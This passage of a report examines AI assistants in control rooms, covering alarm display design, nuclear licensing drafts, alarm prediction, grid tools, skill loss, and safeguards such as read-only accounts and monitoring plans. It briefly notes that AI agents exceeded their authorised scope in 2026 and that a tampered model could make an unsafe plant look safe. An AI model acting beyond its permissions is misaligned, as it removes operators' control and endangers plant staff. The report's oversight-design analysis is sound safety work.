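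| 40 hours, for example to replace a pump seal | 99.7% |

The last threshold is hard to apply because someone has to show that answers given with 99.7 percent confidence are right 99.7 percent of the time. By the earlier formula for error-free trials, that takes about 900 answers at this confidence level without a mistake. For steps that can ruin equipment, it is more sensible to show the approved procedure and generate no advice.

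Some reasons for an assistant to refuse to answer do not depend on the model's confidence, and ordinary software can check for them. For example, it can check whether any current document mentions a pump's tag number, whether a procedure has expired, and whether a reading is more than a minute old. A message that says "no current procedure names this pump" is more reliable than a model's estimate of its own doubt, and it lets the operator know to phone someone.

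The assistant will probably refuse to answer most often during an upset, because the questions are unusual, and operators will resent the refusals. This is acceptable only if operators have another source of guidance, so the company should keep the printed alarm instructions.

### Keeping generated text apart from the process

An operator needs to see at a glance whether a number comes from an instrument or from a language model. Chat windows tend to blur this difference. In the sentence "the level is normal at 48 percent", the number may be a measurement, but "normal" is the model's judgement.

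*When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026) proposes six principles for process plant displays that change with the help of generative AI. The master's thesis, supported by the control system maker ABB, draws on eight interviews and earlier research. The first principle is that the layout stays fixed and changes happen only in predefined areas. The mock-ups put the AI's suggestions in a fixed panel, so the picture of the process remains visible. Another principle is that operators must be able to tell an AI suggestion from a system alarm.

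The people Öberg interviewed wanted a fixed layout because operators learn where everything is and search by position when something goes wrong. One interviewee compared a display that rearranges itself to someone moving the folders on your desktop. Another, who works with an AI monitoring system, found it mostly reliable but said it could freeze when values moved far from normal, which is when an operator most needs help. Öberg therefore recommends that the interface adapt less when time is short or the system is uncertain.

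Control room displays are often mostly grey, with colour reserved for abnormal conditions. Penda's traffic light would be a poor choice for a chemical plant because a red objection from the assistant could look like a red alarm. The assistant's panel needs a design that operators cannot confuse with an alarm.

Öberg's mock-ups do not always distinguish measurements from AI predictions. In one, a warning triangle on the separation tank can mean that an alarm is either active or approaching. If the AI predicts the approaching alarm, the operator cannot tell from the triangle whether an instrument has detected a problem or the AI has predicted one. Another mock-up shows the AI's forecast on the same chart as the measured values, which can work if the forecast has a label and a clearly different line. The mock-ups are static pictures, and the evaluation was a workshop with six designers, so the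 thesis provides sensible advice but no evidence about how operators would perform.

If the assistant proposes a new feed rate and the screen offers an "Apply" button, the operator can accept the change without looking at the column. If there is no such button, the operator has to open the normal feed control, which shows the present value, the limits and the trend, and enter the new value there.

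The case for having operators enter values by hand rests more on reasoning than on direct experiments, although the chatbot users who copied whole paragraphs did tend to keep more of the chatbot's errors. Manual entry can also introduce errors, since a tired operator may type 54 instead of 45. The control system can catch large slips by rejecting values outside a safe range and asking the operator to confirm any big change. Manual entry should apply to text too. An operator should not be able to approve a drafted log entry before filling in the instrument and the time of the work, which the operator knows and the assistant could easily get wrong.

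### One alarm screen in two versions

At 3:10 a.m., an alarm at a chemical plant shows a high pressure difference between the bottom and the top of a column. Liquid may be building up inside, or the pressure instrument may have drifted. For the past two hours, 12 tonnes an hour have gone into the column and only 9.5 have come out, so it has gained five tonnes. The level transmitter reads too low and still shows 48 percent. Technicians have taken the overfill trip out of service.

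Suppose the assistant gets it wrong and blames the pressure instrument.

| Part of the screen | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A red window that covers the picture of the column | A fixed panel beside the picture, in a style no alarm uses |
| First thing the operator sees | "The pressure instrument has drifted. The level is normal, so no action is needed." | The level, the pressure difference, and the flows in and out, straight from the control system |
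| Known problems | Mentioned only if the assistant finds them in the log | The full list of suspect instruments and disabled trips, from the plant's own records |
| The operator's view | Not requested | The operator picks a likely cause, or "don't know", before the assistant's text appears |
| Explanation | Four paragraphs about how such instruments age | Two possible causes, each with a check that would support it or rule it out |
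| Sources | Numbered links | The approved alarm procedure, word for word |
| Confidence | "94 percent", with no record of how often such figures are right | No percentage, and a plain statement of what the assistant could not find |
| Action | A button marked "Accept and silence alarm" | No button; the operator uses the normal controls |

On the bad screen, accepting the wrong explanation is the quickest way to stop the noise. To check the explanation, an operator has to close the window, find the two flows on different displays, and remember what the night log said about the transmitter. The explanation looks sound because everything the assistant wrote is consistent with the 48 percent reading.

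The better screen takes longer to use, perhaps half a minute for the operator's own answer and a minute or two for the check. The company can shorten the process for alarms that leave only a few minutes to respond. In those cases the panel should show the readings, the known problems and the procedure, with no generated text.

If the assistant makes the same mistake on the better screen and puts the drifting pressure instrument first, the operator can still see that inflow exceeds outflow by 2.5 tonnes an hour, that the level transmitter is on the list of suspect instruments, and that the overfill trip is out of service. If still in doubt, the operator can cut the feed, which is easy to reverse, and ask a colleague in the field to read the gauge glass.

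## Assistants already in service

Some nuclear plants and refineries already use AI assistants, and researchers have proposed others for power grids and a particle detector. So far, the published material covers the assistants' intended functions much better than their performance, and most of the results come from the companies that sell them.

### Document search at American nuclear plants

In August 2026, Atomic Canyon, which makes AI tools for nuclear power, opened its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to plants across North America (Atomic Canyon, 2026). It developed NIVA with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association.

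NIVA has two parts so far. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), the Knowledge Assistant answers questions using regulators' guides, INPO standards and EPRI reports, and the Operating Experience Assistant searches accounts of past events at other plants. Atomic Canyon plans to start testing a third part, for troubleshooting, later in 2026.

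The search compares meanings rather than keywords. A model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. An engineer who asks about a leaking seal can therefore find a report that mentions only "water weeping from the pump shaft". But if the engineer asks whether a certain valve has stuck elsewhere and the answer cites three reports, the engineer can't tell from the screen whether the search missed a fourth.

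NIVA covers knowledge that the whole industry shares. A sister product, Neutron, works with a station's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. Atomic Canyon announced its installation at the Diablo Canyon plant in California in November 2024, and it has been in use there since. Neutron is closer than NIVA to the chemical plant's assistant, so an outdated procedure, like the one for the pump, would be a risk there too.

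Several plants tried NIVA for six months before the launch. Atomic Canyon says users have begun to see benefits, but its announcement has no figures for time saved, wrong answers or how often people opened the citations. *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a utility's promise to cut document searches "from hours to seconds", but this is a goal rather than a measured result. Products are also difficult to compare. The industry had no standard benchmarks for the quality and reliability of such tools, according to a September 2025 item carried in Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. Atomic Canyon was working on some with Idaho National Laboratory, a federal nuclear research centre. Because a supplier that helps write a test knows what is in it, a plant should add its own questions.

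Adoption figures need similar care. According to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 of an IEEE Spectrum report from early October 2026, nearly all of the 94 American reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations during the year, and most had accepted. Accepting could mean putting an assistant in the control room, or having a few engineers search old reports from their desks. The same article repeats a claim by Nuclearn, another supplier, that it has more than 65 American partners. Investors also have an interest in such numbers. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which sells AI chips, is one of Atomic Canyon's backers.

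### Sorting defect reports

Nuclear plants also use AI to sort condition reports, which staff write when they notice something wrong. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* describes reports of problems ranging from broken office chairs to leaks and broken pipes. Experienced staff spend tens of hours reviewing them, and Idaho National Laboratory has been developing a tool called MIRACLE to help.

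Sorting determines which defects an engineer examines in a given week, although it looks like clerical work. "Floor damp under feed pump" could be a job for the cleaner or the first sign of a failing seal. If the software gives this report a low priority, nobody acts on it, even though it is correctly worded and still in the system.

Suppose a plant files 10,000 reports a year, 100 of which describe a serious problem, and the software marks 95 of those as urgent. The other five are among perhaps 9,000 low-priority reports. A supervisor who reads 300 of these at random has only about a 15 percent chance of finding any of the five. Running the software on 300 old reports that engineers have already judged serious is more effective. At the same error rate, it would give about 15 of them a low priority, enough to show what kinds of wording cause the errors.

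A simple rule can catch many of the remaining mistakes. Any report that names equipment on the plant's list of safety systems goes to a person, whatever priority the software gives it. The report of the damp floor would still be missed if the feed pump isn't on the list.

### The dispute over licensing paperwork

A company must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that a reactor will be safe before it can build or run one in the United States. The application runs to thousands of pages, and several companies want to use language models to draft it. Bill Gates says TerraPower, the reactor company he founded, uses AI to check its designs and handle paperwork such as NRC permits (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, Cowboy State Daily, 2026).

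The government ran its own test of drafting. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) describes how Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, converted a preliminary safety analysis of a gas-cooled reactor into the form the NRC expects. Gordian generated the 208-page document in a day, while a team would normally need four to six weeks.

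Gordian drafted one chapter of a licence application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), though FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* calls the result a licence application. Gordian retrieved passages from expert-written safety documents and drafted its text from them. Experts had also written instructions for each step, including a rule to use only material it could cite.

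One expert reviewed the chapter. In its announcement, the department praised the chapter's quality, rigour and depth, but a spokesperson told Nuclear News that it was what one would expect of "a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. The spokesperson also said the tool needed to get better at telling a safety limit from an operating range.

That weakness could lead to an alarm being set too high. Suppose the chemical plant's column normally runs at between two and three bar, and its wall can safely take at most six. If a document gives six bar as the top of the operating range, an engineer who relies on it may set the high-pressure alarm at six. The alarm would then sound when the operator has no margin left. Everything in the document except that one number in a table could be correct.

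In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf object to having a model write licensing documents at all. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that licensing is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand its risks and control them, and that the documents are only a means to that end. Engineers gain that understanding by working out what could go wrong, comparing designs and explaining why the chosen one is safe. If a model writes the explanation, the company may get the document without its engineers gaining the understanding.

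Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that review would solve the problem. A model can produce text that appears to meet the regulations but contains small errors and omissions, which even experts may miss because of automation bias. They expect that a review careful enough to find these would probably take longer than writing the document by hand. For comparison, they cite an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools from early 2025.

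The industry usually replies that experts remain in charge. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who uses AI every day, told Cowboy State Daily that AI may get you 70 to 90 percent of the way, but the expert has to examine the result and is responsible for it. An NRC technology official quoted by FedScoop says much the same about the agency's own use of AI. Harter's stronger argument is that time saved on drafting leaves more time to develop and test the safety measures.

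His figure is an impression, not a measurement. Even if it's right, the remaining 10 to 30 percent isn't marked, so the expert has to check all 208 pages to find it.

Guerra and Khlaaf are probably too pessimistic about the time saved in a case like the department's test. If a team of three (the size is a guess) normally takes five weeks, that is about 600 hours of work, or nearly three hours a page. A reviewer could spend an hour on every page, checking each number against its source, and still finish in about a third of the time. But comparing one day with four to six weeks is also misleading, because the one day doesn't include the review.

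Their argument about understanding is harder to answer, and its strength depends on who does the reasoning. In the department's test, experts already understood the reactor's safety from their own analysis, and Gordian rearranged that work for a different regulator. If a company instead asks an AI model for a list of possible accidents and reviews the list, the AI has done the part of the work that licensing is meant to make people do. This also resembles the arrangement that came out worst in Siddique's model, in which the AI drafts and the engineer reviews.

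Even a conversion requires some judgement, as the confusion between limits and ranges shows. It may also be hard to keep the two uses separate. In the longer term, the department plans to use AI to generate preliminary safety analyses, the kind of document that experts wrote for the test.

Some of the other arguments in *Fission for Algorithms* are weaker. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model got fewer than half of a set of factual questions right. Those two models, since replaced by newer ones, had to answer from memory, whereas Gordian worked from supplied documents. Guerra and Khlaaf also contrast the scores with the 95 to 99 percent reliability expected of nuclear systems, but the share of questions a model answers correctly is a different quantity from the share of times a safety system works.

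They also raise two security concerns. Models that draft these documents need access to sensitive designs, and an attacker who tampered with a model could make an unsafe plant look safe in the documents. The test avoided exposing sensitive designs by using open documents. A planned pilot will use companies' real safety analyses, so it will need a secure computing environment.

Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a March 2025 review by two NASA researchers that found no studies of what it costs to generate or assess safety arguments by different methods, or of how automation affects the people who supervise the work. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating Microsoft's generator of nuclear safety documents. The Energy Department is developing a scoring scheme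 for Gordian and a second AI to review Gordian's drafts. The second AI will not be an independent check if it works from the same sources.

In a useful experiment, two teams would get the same source documents. One would write the chapter, and the other would review a generated draft containing planted errors. Counting the errors left in each chapter would test the claim about automation bias. The experimenters could then take the documents away and question both teams about the reactor, as a regulator might. If the reviewers could explain the reactor's safety as well as the writers could, Guerra and Khlaaf's main argument would be much weaker.

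A University of Wyoming project gives a language model a narrower job. Its leader, Laura de Sousa Oliveira, told Cowboy State Daily that the model will link established simulation programs, move data between them and catch common errors, but will not invent physics or make decisions. Software that engineers already know how to test will still do the important calculations. The model could still pass a program the wrong input, but engineers can check for this by rerunning the calculation by hand.

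### Advice on live alarms

A licensing document can wait for a reviewer, but an alarm can't. Two products now bring language models close to alarms.

Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI in July. It combines sensor data with operators' logs, work orders, procedures and design documents to help nuclear staff diagnose faults and deal with alarms in real time. The company says the product's main users are engineers, who usually have more time to look things up than an operator at the controls. It also says that several plants already use the product and now respond to alarms and diagnose faults significantly faster. It gives no figures for either improvement and does not say whether the diagnoses were correct.

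In August, Nuclearn announced plans for "AI-assisted operator decision support", which would move its software closer to the controls. A joint announcement by Nuclearn (2026) and GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators for nuclear plants, describes how this software would use simulator data. The simulators could also help measure the software's risks if instructors planted a wrong diagnosis in training sessions and recorded how many crews accepted it.

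Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant is intended for control room operators. According to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making*, the assistant reads live and historical data from the control system and uses language models, among other methods, to predict alarms and recommend responses. The operator decides what to do with the advice. Chevron and TotalEnergies tried the assistant on working plants, where it predicted alarms five to ten minutes in advance.

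This is close to the limit of a supporting role, and whether it stays within that limit depends on what else protects the plant. The assistant's recommendations cover safety, performance and production, so operators also need to know which of these each recommendation serves. For example, advice to hold the feed steady may be good for this week's output but bad for the column.

The figure of five to ten minutes comes from the pilot, and Express Computer reports no independent confirmation. It also doesn't report how many alarms the assistant missed, or how many it predicted that would never have sounded. The claim would hold even if the assistant predicted only one alarm in ten, each eight minutes early.

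False predictions are especially hard to count. Suppose the assistant predicts a high level in the column, the operator cuts the feed and the alarm never sounds. Either the advice prevented an alarm or there was never going to be one, and the plant's records look the same in both cases.

A company can distinguish false predictions from alarms that operators prevented by hiding a random half of the predictions, as researchers in Copenhagen did with their cardiac arrest alerts. The ordinary alarms still sound, so operators are no worse off than before they had the assistant. If 70 alarms follow 100 hidden predictions, about 30 percent of the predictions are false. If only 40 alarms follow 100 predictions that operators see, their early action has prevented about 30 alarms. Operators who act on every prediction would also make about 30 needless changes to the process for every 100 predictions.

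### Power grids

Grid operators keep supply and demand in balance from minute to minute, and wind, solar power and batteries have made this more complicated. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), an American government laboratory, has proposed an assistant for them called eGridGPT. Global Transmission describes how it would work:

- The operator asks a question, for example how to relieve an overloaded line.
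- The assistant reads live measurements, the estimated state of the grid and calculations of what would happen if a given piece of equipment failed.
- A language model suggests possible actions.
- A digital twin, which is a detailed simulation of the grid, tries them out.
- The operator sees the refined suggestions with the reasoning behind them, and decides.

The simulation is the best part of this design because it checks the model's suggestions against physics rather than relying on how convincing the text is. If the model suggests opening a switch and the digital twin shows that this would overload a second line, the suggestion can be corrected before the operator sees it.

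But the simulation that checks the model can share its errors. If a measurement is wrong, both start from the wrong state of the grid. NREL also expects to train the model partly on data from such simulations, because real data is scarce. If the simulation misrepresents how a large battery behaves, the model may learn the mistake, and the simulation will not detect it. The simulation also tests only the actions it receives, so it cannot show that the model left out a better one.

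NREL plans to test eGridGPT on the exams that American grid operators take. Passing would show that the model has learned the rules, but exam questions supply the necessary facts, while operators often have to work out which readings to trust. The account in Global Transmission gives no results from a working control room.

In 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot for the narrower task of going through the reports that companies file when a power line or generator is out of service. This is much like summarising a shift log. If the assistant leaves out a line that is down for maintenance, planners may count on using it. The risk is easier to control than in a log, though, because each report concerns a particular piece of equipment, so ordinary software can compare the equipment named in the reports with the summary and list whatever is missing.

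### Emergencies on a non-emergency line

Some emergency call centres let AI voice software answer their non-emergency lines, which people call about noise, parked cars or lost property. This frees dispatchers for urgent calls. But some people with an emergency call the wrong number, or don't realise how serious the situation is. For example, a woman may ring about a neighbour who hasn't collected his post, and mention after a minute that she can see him lying on the kitchen floor.

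When software answers a centre's non-emergency line, taking down a noise complaint is a non-safety-critical role, since a mistake only means the caller has to ring again. The role becomes safety-critical when a caller describes a man on the floor, because no dispatcher is listening who could catch the software's mistake before it causes harm. The centre can't avoid this by calling the line "non-emergency", because the name only describes what the centre wants people to use it for.

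Suppose the line takes 100,000 calls a year and one in 200 is really an emergency. If the software recognises 98 percent of the emergencies, it misses ten a year. If the centre has it pass every doubtful call to dispatchers, it might recognise 99.8 percent and miss one, but it would also send them 10,000 ordinary calls. It would still handle about 90,000 calls by itself. A needless transfer takes a minute or two of a dispatcher's time, so the centre should accept a great many of them for each emergency it catches.

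Some transfers should not depend on whether the model understands the caller. Simple rules can send the call to a person if the caller presses a key, falls silent or has to repeat something twice. These rules also help people with a strong accent or a bad connection, whom the software is more likely to misunderstand.

Before the software was introduced, a caller might have waited ten minutes in a queue, where nobody would have recognised an emergency either. A fair comparison with human staff would therefore record how long each real emergency took to reach a dispatcher, with and without the software. To find emergencies the software missed, the centre could look for ambulances sent to the same address within a few hours of a non-emergency call.

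### The detector at CERN

The assistant proposed for CERN would support operators of the Fast Interaction Trigger, which signals when a collision has happened in the ALICE particle experiment. ALICE cannot record physics data without it, so the main consequence of a fault is lost data. Interlocks deal with most faults automatically. Most mistakes by an assistant would therefore do little harm, which makes this a good place to try one out.

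In Mermer and colleagues' design, the read-only pilot would inherit the access rights of the existing control system and log everything it does. A separate program, trained on past incidents, would grade each problem as information, a warning or critical. The language model could use that grade to order and word its advice, but could not change it. A chemical plant could copy this restriction so that reassuring wording from the model could not downgrade a critical fault to a minor one.

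In the later version with command buttons, the operator would also see a preview of the exact low-level operations before confirming, and a conflicting alarm would block the command.

Mermer and colleagues have also planned how to evaluate the assistant, which is more than most suppliers have published. Several of their measures could mislead, however:

| Planned measure | How it could mislead | A possible remedy |
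|---|---|---|
| Operators rate each suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect | An operator who believed a wrong suggestion will rate it as correct | Experts rate it once they know the real cause |
| Time to diagnose a fault, with and without the assistant | Operators may use it mainly for hard faults, or mainly for easy ones | Decide at random when it is available |
| Number of manual interventions per shift | The number also falls if operators miss faults | Count the faults they missed too |
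| Questionnaires on workload and trust | Trust can rise without the answers improving | Compare trust with the experts' ratings |

They also plan to record how often operators call an expert, as a sign of stress. This measure also needs careful interpretation, because fewer calls may mean either that the assistant is helping or that operators have stopped asking for second opinions they need.

### Stated limits and enforced limits

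A stated limit describes what an assistant should not do, or what people should do with its output, while a technically enforced limit works even if nobody remembers it. For example, if the assistant's account on the control system does not have permission to change a value, the system rejects any attempt to do so.

| System | What it reads | What it produces | Who checks | Limit on its role | Published results |
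|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIVA | Industry guides, standards, reports of past events | Answers with citations | The person who asked | Stated: people run the plants | Supplier reports benefits, without figures |
| Equipment AI | Sensor data, logs, work orders, procedures | Diagnoses of faults and alarms | Plant staff | Stated: staff make the decision | Supplier reports faster responses, without figures |
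| Gordian | Safety analyses, regulations | A draft licensing chapter | One expert, in the test | An instruction to use only cited material | One day for 208 pages; one expert's opinion |
| Experion Operations Assistant | Live and past plant data | Predicted alarms, recommendations | The operator | Stated: it supports operators and existing systems | Alarms predicted 5–10 minutes early, in the pilot |
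| eGridGPT (proposal) | Grid measurements, procedures | Recommended actions | A simulation, then the operator | Stated: the operator decides | None |
| CERN assistant (proposal) | Measurements, alarms, documents | Diagnoses, later also proposed commands | The operator, later also a program | Enforced by design: isolated network, access rights, blocked commands | None |

Gordian's citation rule is an instruction to a language model, which can fail to follow it. The rule is enforced only if ordinary software rejects any paragraph without a valid source. Even then, Gordian could cite the right page and still mislabel a safety limit as an operating range.

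Some stated limits are predictions. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make decisions about running nuclear plants in the short or long term, according to IT之家. He can speak for his own company, but others have different plans. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* reports that Idaho National Laboratory wants to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

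A buyer can test whether a limit is enforced by having an engineer log in to a test system with the assistant's account and try to change a set value or silence an alarm. If the attempt succeeds, the system does not enforce the limit the vendor advertised. The promise that "the operator decides" cannot be tested this way, because access rights cannot make an operator look at the column before acting on the assistant's advice.

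There is almost no evidence to help with that second problem. The only published results for the four company-built systems are suppliers' claims and one expert's opinion of a draft, which came from a government department that wants to speed up licensing. None of these results shows how often the assistant was wrong, how often users noticed, or what happened when they didn't. The trials in Copenhagen and Nairobi show that researchers can measure much of this in a working service by randomly choosing which staff or calls get an assistant. A plant considering one of these products could make such a trial a condition of purchase and ask the supplier to let it publish the results.

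## Keeping the role from widening after deployment

A trial before purchase tests an assistant in the role it has at the time. A year later, the same software may have a more dangerous role that nobody decided to give it. Chemical plants usually hold a formal review before anyone changes a pipe or valve, but an assistant's role can widen without any change to the equipment, so nothing triggers the review.

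### Four ways a role widens

Operators may start asking questions outside the approved scope. For example, a company might approve the assistant only for finding procedures. An operator then asks it why an alarm is sounding, gets a sensible answer and tells the next shift. If operators ask 10,000 questions a year and the share about live alarms grows from 2 to 15 percent over a year, the annual number rises from 200 to 1,500. The assistant now explains alarms, a role the company never assessed. Because the chat box accepts any question, operators may not notice that they have gone outside the approved scope.

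The company may also cut staff or paper backups because it has the assistant. For example, it may cut a second night operator who read through the log, or a clerk who kept the printed procedures up to date. The assistant's mistakes are then more likely to reach the plant, even though its answers are no worse than before. The manager who makes the cut may not know that anyone counted the clerk as a safeguard. Outages also become more serious, because a power or network fault can upset the plant and cut off the assistant at the same time. The company would need years to replace an experienced operator, though it could reprint its procedures in a week.

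A supplier's update can suddenly widen the assistant's role. Asked about a procedure, the old version might only show it, while the new one adds a likely cause and a recommended next step. The assistant has then moved from finding information to recommending actions, though most users would call the change an improvement.

Read access can grow into write access. For example, an assistant that reads the shift log may be allowed to save drafts in it because copying them by hand is tedious, and later to file work orders and acknowledge alarms. The IT department may treat each permission as a routine request. Even permission to save drafts matters, because the next shift may rely on an entry that nobody has approved. AI agents exceeded their authorised scope on several occasions in 2026, so an assistant's limits should be enforced technically, not only written in its instructions.

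The company can make these changes visible by listing the assumed staffing, the backups, the model version and the access rights in its written description of each role. A change to any of them should then trigger the same review as a change to a valve.

### Loss of skill

Even if none of these things happens, operators may become worse at working without the assistant, which weakens the barrier they are supposed to provide. The best-known measurement of this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

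Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres switched the system on only on certain days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) in the three months before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

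This observational study compared two periods and had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used the AI. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore have caused the drop. For example, Poland's screening programme stopped temporarily on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission.

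The results with the AI switched on also make the explanation less certain. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In randomised trials, such systems have typically raised detection by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials overstated the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have been doing worse than usual. A change in patients or workload would explain the figures at least as simply.

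Later studies have not found the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after, with no significant change. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in detection without AI over three years at a Japanese hospital, though improvement with practice may have masked a loss.

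Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. They suggest that the effect may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost attention more than skill. The effect would still matter in a chemical plant, because an outage there would interrupt regular use of AI, much as the days without it did in Poland.

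### What is known about control room operators

No comparable before-and-after measurement seems to exist for control room operators who use language models. The concern about skill loss is much older than these models. *Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency*, written by Burress, Grigoleit and Silva at Chevron, describes how automation may be eroding the skills of petrochemical console operators. An NRC report lists declining manual skills among the problems that often arise in highly automated systems.

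Research on seldom-used skills provides indirect evidence. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) reviewed 58 studies, more of them on the process industry than on any other field. It suggests that people may lose complex skills, such as monitoring a process and predicting what it will do, faster than the ability to follow a short procedure. Operators use these complex skills to notice when the assistant is wrong. The review also found that even small refreshers slow the loss.

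Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) report in *What should I do now?* that chemical companies have no refresher standard comparable to those in aviation and shipping. They tested a virtual reality refresher with 24 trainee chemical technicians, who then made fewer errors in emergency scenarios and responded faster. Refreshers can also be done without a simulator. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) compared practice on a simulated process, a test, and mental rehearsal of the steps. A crew could do the test or the mental rehearsal on a quiet night.

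### Technical safeguards

The operational technology guidance from CISA and the other agencies contains several measures that limit what an AI system can reach and how much a plant depends on it.

The agencies prefer that the plant push data out of its control network, so that the AI system never has standing access to that network. In the chemical plant, a server on the control network could send a copy of the log and selected readings to the business network every few minutes, and the assistant would read only the copy. If the link passes data only outward, neither a faulty assistant nor an attacker who has taken over the assistant can use the link to reach the controls. But the readings are always a few minutes old, so the screen has to show their age.

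If the assistant needs current values, it may have to connect directly to the control system. Its account should then be read-only, so that the control system rejects any attempt to change a set value. (The guidance mentions read-only access only in an example about predictive maintenance.) Read-only access is weaker protection than pushing data out, because the connection exists and an administrator can quickly widen the permission. The company should therefore test the account regularly, not only when it buys the system.

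The agencies want every process that depends on AI to have a way back to conventional automation or manual work. They also recommend that the plant's safety and incident procedures cover failure of the AI system and how to bypass the system. The company has to try the plan out on an ordinary day, because a written plan is not enough if the printed procedures are two years old or the only person who knows the manual method has retired.

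The agencies advise companies to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be switched off, with control "given to the operator". "Operator" here seems to mean the company, but the person on shift needs this control too. Each feature should have its own switch. If staff on shift can turn off doubtful alarm explanations only by also turning off the procedure search, they will probably leave both on.

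The agencies recommend testing a model away from the live plant before it goes into service and validating it regularly afterwards. For a language model, this should mean a new test after every update, and the contract should require the supplier to keep the old version running until the company has finished testing. Suppose the old version answered 285 of 300 test questions correctly and the new one answers 290. The new version may have corrected 13 old mistakes and made eight new ones, and an engineer needs to read those eight. The test should also include questions outside the approved scope, to check that the assistant still declines them. The agencies also expect suppliers to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

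### A monitoring plan

Technical limits can deny the assistant access to the controls, but they cannot stop operators from asking it about alarms or a manager from cutting the night shift. The agencies recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs and setting thresholds for returning to systems without AI. The plan below applies these recommendations to the chemical plant, using example numbers.

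| What to measure | How | When to withdraw the role |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | Plant 50 errors every six months | The share may be lower than the risk assessment assumes |
| Questions outside the scope | Compare the time of each question with the alarm log, and read a sample | More than 5 percent of questions concern live alarms |
| Work without the assistant | One drill per crew every three months | A crew cannot finish in the time the plant allows |
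| Effect of an update | Repeat the same 300 questions | Any new answer could cause serious harm |

A planted error can itself cause an accident, so simulator sessions are the safest place for one. In daily work, the company could remove a valve from a drafted permit, as long as a second person knows and stops the permit if the supervisor signs it. Nobody should plant an error in advice about a live alarm or in a log that the next shift will use. The tests should come at irregular times, because people who expect a test check more carefully than usual.

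The log of questions is useful only if operators don't fear it. If managers use it to discipline people, operators may put the same questions to a chatbot on their own phones, where nobody records them. Many questions about alarms may simply mean that the printed alarm instructions are poor, which the company can fix.

In a drill, the crew works without the assistant for part of a shift, writes the handover from the full log and finds a procedure by hand. The company needs to time the same tasks before it introduces the assistant, or it will have nothing to compare the results with. It can also avoid the main weakness of the Polish study by giving the assistant to half of the crews six months before the others. If only the crews with the assistant get slower at working by hand, a hard winter or a new manager is unlikely to be the cause.

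Suppose a tank overflows after 15 minutes, and a crew that used to find the right procedure in the written backup in 12 minutes now takes 20. The crew can no longer use the backup in time, so unless an automatic trip protects the tank, the assistant has become safety-critical. Withdrawing it at once would leave the crew worse off than before it arrived, so the company has to provide printed instructions and practice first. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, as saying that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". With regular drills, the company will at least discover a loss of skill before an outage.

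The company should set the thresholds before it introduces the assistant, because after a year many people will have reasons to keep it. A shift supervisor should be able to withdraw a role immediately, without asking anyone. Restoring it should require a review by someone who does not depend on the assistant to meet a production target.

### Fifty planted errors

Suppose operators catch 41 of 50 planted errors, or 82 percent. Another 50 errors would probably give a somewhat different figure, so the company needs a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's formula is suitable for a small sample:

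(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

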